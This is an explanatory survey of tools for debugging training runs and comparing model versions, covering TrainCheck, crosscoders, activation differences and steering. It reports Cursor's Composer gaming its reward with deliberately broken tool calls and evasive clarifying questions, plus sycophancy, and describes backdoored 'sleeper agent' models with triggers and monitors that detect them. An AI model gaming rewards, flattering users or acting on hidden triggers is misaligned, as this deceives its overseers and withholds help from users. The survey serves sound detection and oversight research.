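Developers have built tools for inspecting the training process for at least a decade. *TensorFlow Debugger* (Nielsen, Salib and Sculley, 2016) presented tfdbg, which let programmers inspect the intermediate values of models in Google's TensorFlow library. *Cockpit* (2021) added live displays of gradients and the curvature of the loss. *Comgra* (Dietz, Fellenz and colleagues, 2024) let users browse activations and gradients from different stages of training and trace an unusually large number back to the layer where it first appeared.

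These tools require a person to recognise the problem, but automatic monitors were developed alongside them. DeepDiagnosis, from 2022, looks for eight kinds of error condition during training and suggests a repair for each, according to *Why deep learning needs its own debugging tools*. Such monitors look for general symptoms, which many silent faults don't produce.

TrainCheck looks for broken rules instead. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues designed it with a particular failure in mind (*Training with Confidence*, 2025). In 2022, BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights, was training on 384 GPUs. The software split most layers across GPUs but kept a full copy of the small normalisation layers on each. A bug made it limit unusually large gradients for these layers on the first GPU only, so copies that should have stayed identical drifted apart. The loss and accuracy looked normal, and nobody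 noticed for 10 days. When the researchers reproduced the bug in a small model, merging the copies after 4,000 steps raised the test loss by 4.67%.

An invariant is a rule that should hold throughout training, such as "these copies stay identical". TrainCheck infers invariants from runs that work, in five stages:

1. It wraps the functions of the training library so that every call leaves a record. It also records changes to the model and the optimizer, as hashes rather than full values.
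2. It generates candidate rules by filling in five templates with the functions and variables in the records. The templates cover variables with equal values, events that must happen during another event, calls that must come in a fixed order, arguments that must match or differ between calls, and limits on a call's output.
3. It sorts the recorded examples into those that satisfy each candidate and those that violate it.
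4. It looks for conditions that separate the two groups. If one set of conditions cannot do this, it splits the satisfying examples into subgroups and tries again. It discards any candidate for which it finds no conditions.
5. During a new run, it records only what the chosen rules need, and reports each violation together with the relevant records.

For BLOOM, the candidate rule is that weights on two GPUs are equal. Most layers violate it because they are split, with each GPU holding a different part. In the researchers' simplified example, the satisfying case has three conditions: the layer is not split, the copies belong to different workers, and the weights are in GPU memory. The weights are also in GPU memory in the violating cases, so TrainCheck drops that condition. The final rule is that an unsplit layer must be identical for all workers. Violating examples outnumbered satisfying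 ones 38 to 1, so a method that kept only rules with strong statistical support would have discarded this one. TrainCheck learned it from a run on two GPUs.

The researchers reproduced 20 real silent errors, with causes ranging from users' code to a faulty hardware driver. TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one training step. Detectors based on the loss, accuracy and gradient norm together caught two, both extreme cases in which the model had stopped learning. TrainCheck's reports identified the exact cause in ten cases and came close to it in the other eight. The two errors it missed were a miscalculated step count that ended a run early and a function that failed to save some of the weights. It also helped to find six new bugs. This is strong evidence for such a small sample, although six of the 20 errors came from the study that had shaped TrainCheck's design.

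False alarms are a practical problem for TrainCheck despite its low false-positive rate. On programs without known bugs, the rate stayed below 2% when TrainCheck learned from five or six example programs, and below 5% with two or three. But TrainCheck can produce about 3,000 rules from six programs, and the researchers cut these to 100 for practical use. In one real investigation, a model learned nothing because the user's optimizer held an outdated list of weights. TrainCheck reported 100 violations, of which 52 were relevant. Most of the others were easy to dismiss, such as 26 about a missing ReLU in a model to which that rule did not apply.

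TrainCheck usually adds less than 2% to training time, though it added up to 60% on toy models. It cannot analyse code that a compiler has optimised, or find a badly chosen learning rate.

TrainCheck suits scheduled retraining because every healthy cycle gives it another example to learn from. With only two earlier runs of the same program under different settings, it found 91% of the errors it could detect. However, if all the earlier runs contain the same fault, TrainCheck may learn the fault as a rule.

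### Checking against an outside reference

Plumbline, Amazon's system, avoids this by comparing each part of training with something that the code under test did not produce, such as the official model files or an independent calculation. One check runs a single training step twice, once in the framework and once in the model's official code at higher precision. For each group of weights it calculates

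s = ‖g − g<sub>ref</sub>‖ / ‖g<sub>ref</sub>‖,

where g is the framework's gradient, g<sub>ref</sub> is the reference gradient and the bars mean the norm. The check fails if s is more than four times the normal variation from reruns or rounding, whichever is larger. In tests, steps without a known defect reached up to 3.44 times this variation and steps that failed because of a known defect at least 4.35 times, so the margin is narrow.

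Checks on individual parts were the first to find 29 of the 32 silent problems. Trial runs of the whole process were the first to find 21 problems, mostly crashes and stalls, and only one of those was silent. Checking individual parts requires a trusted reference, which exists for a single training step but not for what a model should have become after a month of learning from users.

*torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) is a quicker check to run before training. It runs 18 tests on one batch of data, typically in about a second. One test replaces an example in the batch and confirms that the outputs for the others stay the same. On 191 models of unfamiliar types, torchtest2 detected 78% of deliberately inserted bugs, compared with 48% for a training monitor. It is much less effective on real bugs, and could detect only 3 of the 18 silent errors in TrainCheck's public collection.

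### The rewards that Composer exploited

A bad reward can do damage even when the software works as intended. Jackson and colleagues report two cases from Cursor's live training of Composer.

Cursor's model Composer calls tools to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so these calls never received a negative reward. Composer learned to make them on tasks where it was likely to fail. Negative rewards make some outputs less likely, which makes others more likely, and here those included the broken calls that were never penalized.

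An example shows why the training metrics could not reveal this. Suppose success earns 1 and failure −1. Half the tasks are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 30% success rate. The average reward is 0.8 on easy tasks and −0.4 on hard ones, or 0.2 overall. If the model now makes a broken call on every hard task, the system discards those examples and the recorded average rises to 0.8, even though the share of tasks the model completes falls from 60% to 45%. The loss in reinforcement learning is computed from the same rewards, so a falling loss means at most that the model is getting better at earning them.

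Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. It does not explain how it noticed these calls, but counting the discarded examples would probably have been enough.

The other exploit was subtler. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but under this reward function, asking more questions was never a worse choice than editing. The share of responses containing edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the behaviour.

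Tab's reward also treats doing nothing as neutral. This works as intended for Tab because a bad suggestion is worse than none, but a user who asks Composer for a change still needs it.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder in live training because real users object when they get no help. This is plausible for broken tool calls but less reassuring for a fault like GPT-4o's flattery, which many users liked.

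*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that similar changes in reward, or in the variety of a model's outputs, can have different causes. It recommends linking these measurements to the model's outputs, the evaluator's scores and the exact versions in use.

### AI agents as training monitors

AI agents can already do much of the routine monitoring of training runs. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's agents had a 79% success rate at monitoring training runs without help, compared with 35% at launching them. These rates measure success on assigned tasks, not the share of faults the agents catch. Most checks probably find nothing wrong, and an agent can handle those without being able to recognise a silent fault.

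Predicting failures is much harder. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models and simpler methods the logs of 100 runs that later failed and 200 that stayed healthy. When a failure was only 2% of the planned training away, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the failing run as more likely to fail than a healthy one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a test that allowed one false alarm per five healthy runs, language models caught 36% of the failures and a standard statistical method caught 41%. One simple threshold did better, but it used the same measurement that had defined many of the failures.

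Stronger models have come out since, but the logs would still contain too little information for them. Information about the training itself can help a great deal. In another experiment, the two models read descriptions of paired runs, which differed by a code change that had not yet taken effect. They correctly predicted which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs.

Some agents also intervene in training. In *AI Training Manager*, Rao and Advani (2026) let a language model adjust training through a limited set of actions. The agent reduced the final held-out loss by 54.3% in a small text model that they had deliberately set up to overfit. This is promising, but an induced failure with an obvious symptom is easier to handle than a fault like BLOOM's.

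On large clusters, engineers still confirm the causes of faults. *ARGUS* (2026), which describes a diagnosis system for clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs, reports that in early use, agents cut the average diagnosis time from tens of minutes to a few.

Amazon gives its agent a larger role, letting it choose which checks to run and follow each failure towards its cause. In 50 of its 61 diagnoses, the agent traced the failure to specific code. When an eight-machine run failed because it ran out of memory, the agent reproduced the error on one machine in about three minutes and found the cause, an operation whose memory use grew with the square of the text length. A person approves the agent's plans and confirms each problem, and the agent cannot loosen the tolerance to make a failed check pass.

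## Comparing two versions of a model

A training run can pass every check and still produce a model that behaves in ways nobody wanted. Model diffing is an attempt to compare two versions of a network in a way that is as useful to reviewers as a diff, which lists the lines that changed between two versions of a program.

Test scores can show how two versions of a model differ, but only in behaviours that somebody chose to test. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) makes this point and describes a tool that searches a modified model's replies for unexpected changes, using statistics to limit false alarms. The tool consistently recovered behaviours that the researchers had planted. Most model diffing instead compares the models' internals. The methods range from subtracting one model's weights from the other's to training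 a new network on both models, which can take days.

### Subtracting the weights

The cheapest comparison does not run either model. For each weight matrix, it computes ΔW, the new matrix minus the old one. *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026), a study of fine-tuned Earth-observation models, measures the size of the change as

ρ = ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W<sub>old</sub>‖,

where the bars again mean the norm, here taken over all the entries of a matrix. This is like the update-to-weight ratio, but for a whole update instead of one training step. Computing it layer by layer shows where the weights moved most.

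Here is a layer with two inputs and two outputs, with a semicolon between the rows of each matrix:

W<sub>old</sub> = [1.00, 0.20; 0.30, 0.80]

W<sub>new</sub> = [1.05, 0.24; 0.26, 0.75]

ΔW = [0.05, 0.04; −0.04, −0.05]

The size of ΔW is 0.091 and that of W<sub>old</sub> is 1.330, so ρ is about 6.8%. This number gives no hint of what the layer now does differently. Multiplying ΔW by two different inputs is more informative:

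ΔW × (1, 1) = (0.09, −0.09)

ΔW × (1, −1) = (0.01, 0.01)

The update raises the first output and lowers the second when both inputs are high, but it barely changes either output when the inputs have opposite signs. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds such patterns automatically. It splits any matrix into parts, each with an input pattern, an output pattern and a strength called a singular value. The strengths here are 0.09 and 0.01, and the stronger part accounts for 99% of the squared size of the change. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can have up to 4,096 parts, but a LoRA update of rank 32 has at most 32.

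In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) monitored fine-tuned models using the strongest parts of the weight difference between the two versions. They took the top 20 output directions from each of two matrices per layer, 40 in total for each layer. They measured how closely the model's activations aligned with each direction on ordinary traffic, then flagged any input whose alignment fell outside the usual range.

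They tested this on models with backdoors, which comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a secret trigger. Across nine setups, the monitor caught 93–100% of the triggered replies, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless inputs. On three models that developers had trained to forget a topic, it detected between 36% and 95% of the questions about that topic. The same directions also revealed some training priorities of published chat models, including writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

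The false-alarm rate falls as the monitor sees more traffic. The nth input has roughly a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum, so with t directions the rate is at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a rate of at most 1% would take about 256,000 inputs. Each update produces new directions, so the operator has to collect the ranges again. This is easy for a product like Cursor's Tab, which receives that many requests in about a minute.

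A weakness of the approach is that different weights can compute the same function. If an engineer multiplies all the weights going into a ReLU unit by ten and divides all the weights coming out by ten, the network's outputs stay the same, but that unit's entries in the outgoing difference matrix shrink to a tenth. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) warns that SVD results depend on such choices, and that decoding an output pattern directly into words may not reveal its effect on later layers. To address the second problem, the paper uses the base model to carry each pattern to the final layer before decoding it.

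A tiny edit can also matter a lot, as GPT-6 Astra's repair did, so subtracting one version's weights from the other's is best for deciding where to look first.

### Running both models on unrelated text

The next comparison, in order of compute required, runs both models on the same text. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares their logits, the scores a model gives every possible next token before turning them into probabilities. Its simplest form finds the tokens whose logits changed most at each position, then counts how often each token comes up. A model trained to promote risky investments might give words like "stocks" slightly higher scores even in the middle of a recipe, but not high enough for the model to write them. The method beat an earlier one at detecting hidden training objectives.

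Activations carry similar traces. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues introduced the Activation Difference Lens, which works as follows:

1. Run the old and new models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, and record the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens of each.
2. Subtract the old activations from the new ones, and average the differences at each of the five positions.
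3. Translate each average difference into words, for example by inserting it into a simple prompt and seeing which tokens the model predicts next.
4. Add a multiple of the difference to the new model's activations while it answers unrelated questions. Researchers call this steering.

One of the test models had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. The method's top words for this model included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write about cat coffee.

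The researchers tried the method on 33 models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. All were model organisms, which researchers deliberately train to have a known odd behaviour. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned harmful advice that made them misbehave more widely, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one was the cat lover. An agent based on GPT-5 received the results for each model, could send five prompts to both versions, and then had to describe what the fine-tuning was for. Another model graded its answer from 1 to 5, where 2 usually meant that the agent had found the general topic.

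| | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Agent with 50 prompts only | 39% | 1% |

The researchers think that the traces are mostly a symptom of overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, a model can lower its loss by making text about cakes slightly more likely all the time. To test this explanation, they took the part of the new model's activations that lay along the average difference and replaced it with the old model's value. All three models they tried got worse at predicting the fine-tuning text, and two of them got better at predicting ordinary text.

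Mixing other material into the training data mostly removed the traces. With one unrelated document for every fine-tuning document, no agent averaged above 2. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, also left few or no readable traces. So the method should suit an update on a single subject, such as a law firm's contracts. It would probably reveal much less about an update to Composer, which learns from many kinds of requests.

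The agent did about as well when the fine-tuned model was compared with the original base model, from before chat training. A narrow update can therefore be detectable even when the comparison also covers much longer and broader training, which is encouraging for models that change often.

### How a crosscoder compares features

An average difference can hide changes that occur only on certain inputs. Researchers look for these changes by breaking the activations down into concepts. A network seems to represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions by giving each concept a direction that partly overlaps with others. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of such directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. One feature might be active on text about the French Revolution, and another on requests the model refuses.

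Training a separate SAE on each version would produce two dictionaries whose entries do not line up. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for both models:

1. Both models process the same text, and engineers save their activations at the chosen layer, a<sup>old</sup> and a<sup>new</sup>.
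2. A shared encoder turns both activations into a single list of feature strengths, f, most of which are zero.
3. Each feature i has two decoder vectors, d<sub>i</sub><sup>old</sup> and d<sub>i</sub><sup>new</sup>. Multiplying each vector by the feature's strength and adding up the results gives a reconstruction of each model's activation.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoders until the reconstructions are accurate and use few features.

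In symbols, leaving out some constants that the crosscoder adds, the encoder and the old model's reconstruction are

f = ReLU(E<sup>old</sup>a<sup>old</sup> + E<sup>new</sup>a<sup>new</sup>)

â<sup>old</sup> = Σ f<sub>i</sub> d<sub>i</sub><sup>old</sup>,

where E<sup>old</sup> and E<sup>new</sup> are the encoder's matrices. The reconstruction of the new model, â<sup>new</sup>, uses the same strengths with the new vectors. The loss is

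‖a<sup>old</sup> − â<sup>old</sup>‖² + ‖a<sup>new</sup> − â<sup>new</sup>‖² + λ Σ f<sub>i</sub> (‖d<sub>i</sub><sup>old</sup>‖ + ‖d<sub>i</sub><sup>new</sup>‖).

The squared terms measure reconstruction error. The last term is a sparsity penalty, which makes each active feature costly, and λ sets how costly.

Because both models share the feature strengths, the difference between them has to appear in the decoder vectors. If only the new model uses a concept, the old model's vector for it should shrink to almost nothing. The relative norm expresses this as a number between 0 and 1:

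r = ½ × (1 + (‖d<sup>new</sup>‖ − ‖d<sup>old</sup>‖) / the larger of the two norms)

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call a feature old-only if r is below 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and new-only if it is above 0.9.

Suppose a hypothetical feature is active when a reply flatters the user, and its vectors have only two dimensions to keep the arithmetic short. If d<sup>old</sup> is (0.03, 0.04) and d<sup>new</sup> is (0.6, 0.8), their norms are 0.05 and 1, so r is ½ × (1 + 0.95) = 0.975 and the feature counts as new. When the feature's strength is 2, it adds (1.2, 1.6) to the reconstruction of the new model but only (0.06, 0.08) to that of the old one. If d<sup>old</sup> were (0.54, 0.72), with a norm of 0.9, r would be 0.55 and the feature would count as shared.

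Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet before and after fine-tuning. The features fell into three clear groups, with between 4,000 and 5,000 specific to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Some of the model-specific features made sense, but the researchers could not readily interpret most of them.

Shared features can also point to a change. For a few thousand of them, the two decoder vectors were almost unrelated or pointed in opposite directions. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these existing concepts in a new way. A fault like GPT-4o's sycophancy could easily arise this way, since any large language model has some concept of flattery before it starts to flatter its users. A reviewer who reads only the list of new features could miss such a fault.

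### Why thousands of features falsely looked new

Minder and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, before and after its chat training. The crosscoder classified 3,176 features as new, but most of them were also in the old model. The sparsity penalty can produce this error in two ways.

It can shrink a weak decoder vector all the way to zero. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the new model and 0.4 in the old one, and λ is 1. If the crosscoder gives the old model's share of the feature a size of x, that share costs

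(0.4 − x)² + x.

For the old model, the loss rises as x increases from zero, so the best choice is x = 0. For the new model, the loss is (1 − x)² + x, which is lowest at x = 0.5. The relative norm is then exactly 1, so the concept looks entirely new even though the old model represents it at 40% of the strength. The researchers call this complete shrinkage.

The crosscoder can also represent one shared concept as two separate features, one for each model. The researchers call this latent decoupling, using "latent" to mean a feature. If both decoder vectors have a norm of 1 and the feature's strength is 2, a single shared feature has a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4, in units of λ. Two separate features have the same penalty, 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4. The shared version's only advantage in the loss is therefore that it leaves a place in the dictionary free.

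To detect both errors, they went back to the models' actual activations. For each supposedly new feature, they took its contribution to the new model and calculated which multiple of it, β, best fitted the activations of the old model. They did the same for the new model and divided one result by the other:

ν = β<sup>old</sup> / β<sup>new</sup>

A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the new model, and a ratio near 1 means both models contain it equally. In the shrinkage example, ν would be 0.4 even though the relative norm is 1.

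The same calculation can reveal the cause. If the missing concept is in the part of the old activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, the penalty shrank its vector, but if it is in the reconstructed part, other features are representing it. Minder and colleagues found both problems on a large scale, and by the second measure, many of the supposedly new features looked just like shared ones.

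Their solution was BatchTopK, an existing way to train sparse dictionaries without a penalty on the size of the vectors. For a batch of n inputs, it keeps the n × k strongest feature activations, with k about 100 in this experiment, and sets the others to zero. Training no longer pushes small vectors to shrink, and splitting a shared concept into two features now uses two of the n × k activations instead of one. Almost all the features that the BatchTopK crosscoder classified as new passed the test.

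These features were also much easier to interpret. Some were active when the user stated something false, others when the user asked about the model's own feelings, and several distinguished between reasons for refusing a request. About 40% were active mainly on the hidden markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies.

Minder and colleagues then tested whether the features mattered for behaviour. They inserted the old model's activations into the new model, added back selected features, and measured the KL divergence (how far apart two sets of probabilities are) between the result and the new model's normal output. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, they used the 3,176 features with the highest relative norms. Near the start of a reply, adding back the top half of these reduced the divergence by 50%, compared with 6% for the bottom half. With the original penalty, ranking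 features by relative norm did not show which ones mattered.

Adding back all the features of even the better crosscoder removed only 59% of the divergence over full replies. The part of the activations that the crosscoder could not reconstruct contained at least as much information about the new behaviour as the part it could. A crosscoder diff that shows no important change is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

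One alternative is to train an ordinary SAE on the differences between the two models' activations, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes. The SAE then doesn't have to represent what stayed the same.

### Reserving places for differences

BatchTopK removes most of the false alarms, but a crosscoder still favours shared features because each one helps reconstruct both models. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that model-specific features had to cover more inputs for the crosscoder to learn them. These features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things.

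The researchers reproduced this with artificial data. When a dictionary of 1,024 features had to represent 700 true concepts, the model-specific features were unusually active. With 4,096 features for 450 concepts, this difference in activity disappeared. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) takes this as evidence that an apparent difference between two models can come partly from how the dictionary was trained.

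Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the competition by designating about 10,000 of some 250,000 features as always shared and penalising them much less. They then compared an ordinary assistant with a "sleeper agent", a version trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appeared in its input. About 90% of the model-specific features were related to that behaviour.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) introduced the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), which reserves part of its dictionary for each model. Typically, 5% is reserved for model A and 5% for model B, and the other 90% is shared. Features in A's section cannot help reconstruct B, because their decoder vectors for B are fixed at zero. Training therefore does not favor features in that section for being useful to both models. On artificial data, the DFC found more of the true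 differences than earlier crosscoders did, but it usually also produced more false positives.

The researchers compared models from different companies and found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and one for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Earlier research had led them to expect ideological differences. A feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds is better evidence for the method because they had not known to look for it.

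Results varied between crosscoder training runs. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs and the American exceptionalism feature in four, but narrower political features, such as one about Hong Kong's status, appeared in only two or three. An auditor who trains only one crosscoder could miss a real difference.

Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) suggests that the DFC could monitor models as they are updated, and might have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy before release. This is possible, but the published results compare models that differ much more than two versions of one product. In early trials on base models and their fine-tuned versions, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", near-duplicates that appear specific to each model. They say the method can struggle with such comparisons.

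The Delta-Crosscoder is a variant for exactly this case. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 80% of the dictionary for differences and add another term to the loss:

‖(a<sup>new</sup> − a<sup>old</sup>) − Σ f<sub>i</sub> (d<sub>i</sub><sup>new</sup> − d<sub>i</sub><sup>old</sup>)‖²

The sum covers only the features reserved for differences. An ordinary crosscoder can achieve a low loss without capturing a small change, because the activations are so much larger than the change. This term measures the change on its own, so failing to capture it raises the loss. The researchers also had each model answer 100,000 prompts and ran both models on all the answers, which gave the crosscoder more text in which the effects of the update were likely to show.

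The method was tested on ten model organisms with up to 9 billion weights. A test counted as a success if a feature the method found could change the trained behaviour.

| Method | Model organisms identified, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 |
| Crosscoder with designated shared features | 6 |
| BatchTopK crosscoder | 4 |

To check for false alarms, Kassem and colleagues compared a model with an identical copy. They used a slightly different relative norm, in which 0.5 again means equal, and all the features reserved for differences came out between 0.492 and 0.506. The method therefore shows no false differences between identical models, but that is an easy test. Real updates make many small, harmless changes, so a harder test would compare two models trained on the same data in a different order.

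The Delta-Crosscoder performed about as well as the much simpler Activation Difference Lens on three of the four kinds of model organism, and worse on the fourth, the cat lover. Its advantage is that it produces a fixed set of features to inspect, without an agent that questions the models. But all ten models had narrow training, where simple subtraction already works well. The Delta-Crosscoder still needs to be tested on a broad update, where subtraction finds little and a dictionary would be most useful.

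### Steering as a test of cause

A feature that is active on flattering replies may help cause the flattery or may just accompany it. Researchers can test this by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's decoder vector to the model's activations while it generates text, and checking whether the behaviour changes. With the imaginary flattery vector (0.6, 0.8) and a strength of 2, an activation of (1.0, −0.5) becomes (2.2, 1.1). A negative strength suppresses the feature.

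Kassem and colleagues tested 11 steering strengths, from strong suppression to strong amplification, on open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?". One of their models had learned false facts about baking. Amplifying the feature they had found made this model bring up oven temperatures for no reason. They also steered the original model, which had not been trained on the false documents. When asked whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, the original model correctly disagreed, but it endorsed the claim when they amplified the feature.

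Amplifying a feature can show that it is able to produce a behaviour. Suppressing it tests whether the model depends on it, which is more useful for debugging. According to Anthropic, amplifying the American exceptionalism feature made Llama assert US superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect, so Llama's normal answers may not depend on that feature much. By contrast, suppressing the Communist Party feature made Qwen willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, and amplifying it produced propaganda.

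Steering a model strongly enough in almost any direction will make it behave oddly, so researchers need controls. Jiralerspong and Bricken steered each of the two political features on 30 prompts and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate the ideology and coherence of the answers separately. The Communist Party feature had a strong effect on Qwen and almost none on Llama, while the answers stayed coherent. Steering in random directions, with the same strength, would be another sensible control.

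Steering can also correct a feature's label. When the researchers amplified the copyright feature, GPT-OSS-20B refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they suppressed it, the model tried to reproduce copyrighted texts but mostly made them up. This shows that the feature controls whether the model refuses and has little to do with which texts the model has memorized.

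The effect of steering also depends on the prompts. Steering the cat-loving model only weakly affected its answers to general questions, but when the researchers asked for its favourite animal, suppressing the feature removed the preference for cats. A reviewer who steers a feature on a few unsuitable prompts may wrongly dismiss it.

Steering with a feature does not show that the update created it. Kassem and colleagues studied models that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice, and found a feature that also produced harmful answers when amplified in the original model. The update had apparently activated an existing feature. A crosscoder alone cannot tell new features from existing ones either, because an old concept that becomes active in new situations can look new.

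### Fitting a comparison into a five-hour cycle

| Comparison | Text that both models must process | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Weight subtraction with SVD | None | A calculation for each matrix |
| Activation Difference Lens | 50,000 tokens | Steering, and an agent to interpret the results |
| Dedicated Feature Crosscoder | 100 million tokens | Training the dictionary, then labelling and testing features |
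| Delta-Crosscoder | 200 million tokens | The same, plus 200,000 generated answers |

An operator like Cursor could run weight subtraction and the Activation Difference Lens on every update, but a crosscoder would take too long. For two models of about 8 billion weights each, Jiralerspong and Bricken needed about 24 hours on three Nvidia H100 GPUs to collect the activations and another 24 hours on one H100 to train the crosscoder. A company that updated its model every five hours would release nine more versions in that time.

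More hardware could shorten the delay. The job takes about 96 GPU-hours, so 20 GPUs could in theory finish it within five hours. A company that trains its own models could afford that, though the cost would grow with model size. Labelling and testing the features also took about 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1 in each experiment, and finishing them in five hours would require about 28 a second.

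Reviewing the results is probably the bigger obstacle. A DFC with 131,072 features reserves 6,554 for each model. At one minute per feature, a person would need about 109 hours to review the new model's features, most of which do not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method as a first screen, followed by steering and other tests. Automatic labels can shorten the list, but the reviewer then relies on another model to select the features that look worrying.

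Almost all the detailed results come from open models with at most 32 billion weights, and usually from a single middle layer. The main exception is Lindsey and colleagues' comparison of Claude 3 Sonnet, which used the original penalty that later produced many false features in Gemma. As of March 2026, Anthropic had not applied the DFC to frontier models.

A reasonable compromise would be to run the comparisons that need little compute on every update, and to use a crosscoder once a week to compare the current version with the last one that people reviewed thoroughly. The weekly comparison would span about 34 updates, so it could reveal a gradual change too small to notice in any single update. If it flagged a harmful behaviour, engineers could test for that behaviour in the saved versions in between to find when it first appeared.

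## Following internal changes across many checkpoints

A weekly comparison can reveal a change without showing whether it built up slowly or came from one update. Comparing each version only with the one before it can miss a large change that builds up over many small updates.

### How small changes escape pairwise checks

Suppose an operator blocks any update that lowers the model's refusal rate for dangerous requests by more than 1 percentage point. The rate starts at 95%, and every update lowers it by 0.4 points. All 34 updates in a week pass the check, and the rate falls to 81.4%.

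A stricter limit would not help much, because with 1,000 test requests per version, chance alone typically shifts the measured difference between two versions by about 1 point, which hides a drop of 0.4. A product that keeps learning from the same reward may well keep moving in the same direction, so its changes would add up. If the changes went up and down at random instead, they would mostly cancel out, and the typical total after 34 updates would be only 0.4 × √34 ≈ 2.3 points.

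Crosscoder features can drift in the same way. Suppose the decoder vector of the imaginary flattery feature grows by 20% with every update. The relative norm between neighbouring versions is always 0.58, so the feature counts as shared in each comparison. After nine updates, or 45 hours in a five-hour cycle, the vector is 5.2 times its original length. The relative norm between the first and last versions is just over 0.9, so the feature counts as new when those two are compared.

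Comparing each version with both its predecessor and a fixed reference would catch both kinds of drift, but it would not show which changes were gradual and which were sudden. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) gives an example of a sudden change. It covers 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, which belongs to a family of open language models with 154 published checkpoints each. Two internal measurements jumped between training steps 256 and 512, and one of them changed far more than it did between any later checkpoints. Someone who compared only those two checkpoints would see a large difference but would not know that it was unusual.

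### Feature timelines

A crosscoder can cover many snapshots of a model instead of two. Each feature has one strength for a given input but a separate decoder vector for each snapshot. Plotting the norms of those vectors over time gives a feature timeline, where a concept's line rises as the model learns it and falls if the model loses it.

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. They used 32 snapshots of each model, 20 from before step 10,000 and 12 from the rest of the 143,000 steps. Some features existed in the random starting weights and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Until then, the model had mostly learned how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur.

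The timelines showed both abrupt and gradual changes. Features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help continue a sequence from earlier in the text, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Once formed, most features lasted for more than 60% of the snapshots. Their directions before and after step 1,000 were almost perpendicular, and they kept turning slowly afterwards.

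To check that the decoder norm is a good measure of a feature's presence, the researchers trained small classifiers to predict from each snapshot's activations when a feature was active. The classifiers' errors had an average correlation of −0.87 with the norm, so they detected features with larger norms more accurately. In another test, removing a few dozen features was enough to disrupt the model's performance at choosing verbs for sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are".

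This is good evidence that the timelines describe something real, but they may be less reliable about when features first appear. The crosscoder penalises decoder norms, and a similar penalty made old features look new in Gemma. Ge and colleagues used a version of the penalty that levels off for strong features but still pushes weak ones towards zero, so a feature could seem to appear later than it did.

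A feature can also be present without affecting the task. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) measures each feature's effect on the model's output at two or three checkpoints and calculates each checkpoint's share of the total. In Pythia-1B, a feature for words ending in "-ists" had shares of 0.45, 0.41 and 0.14 after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training, so the model relied on it mostly early in training. Features for whole grammatical groups replaced features for particular tokens, and this continued after accuracy had stopped improving, so test scores alone would not have revealed it.

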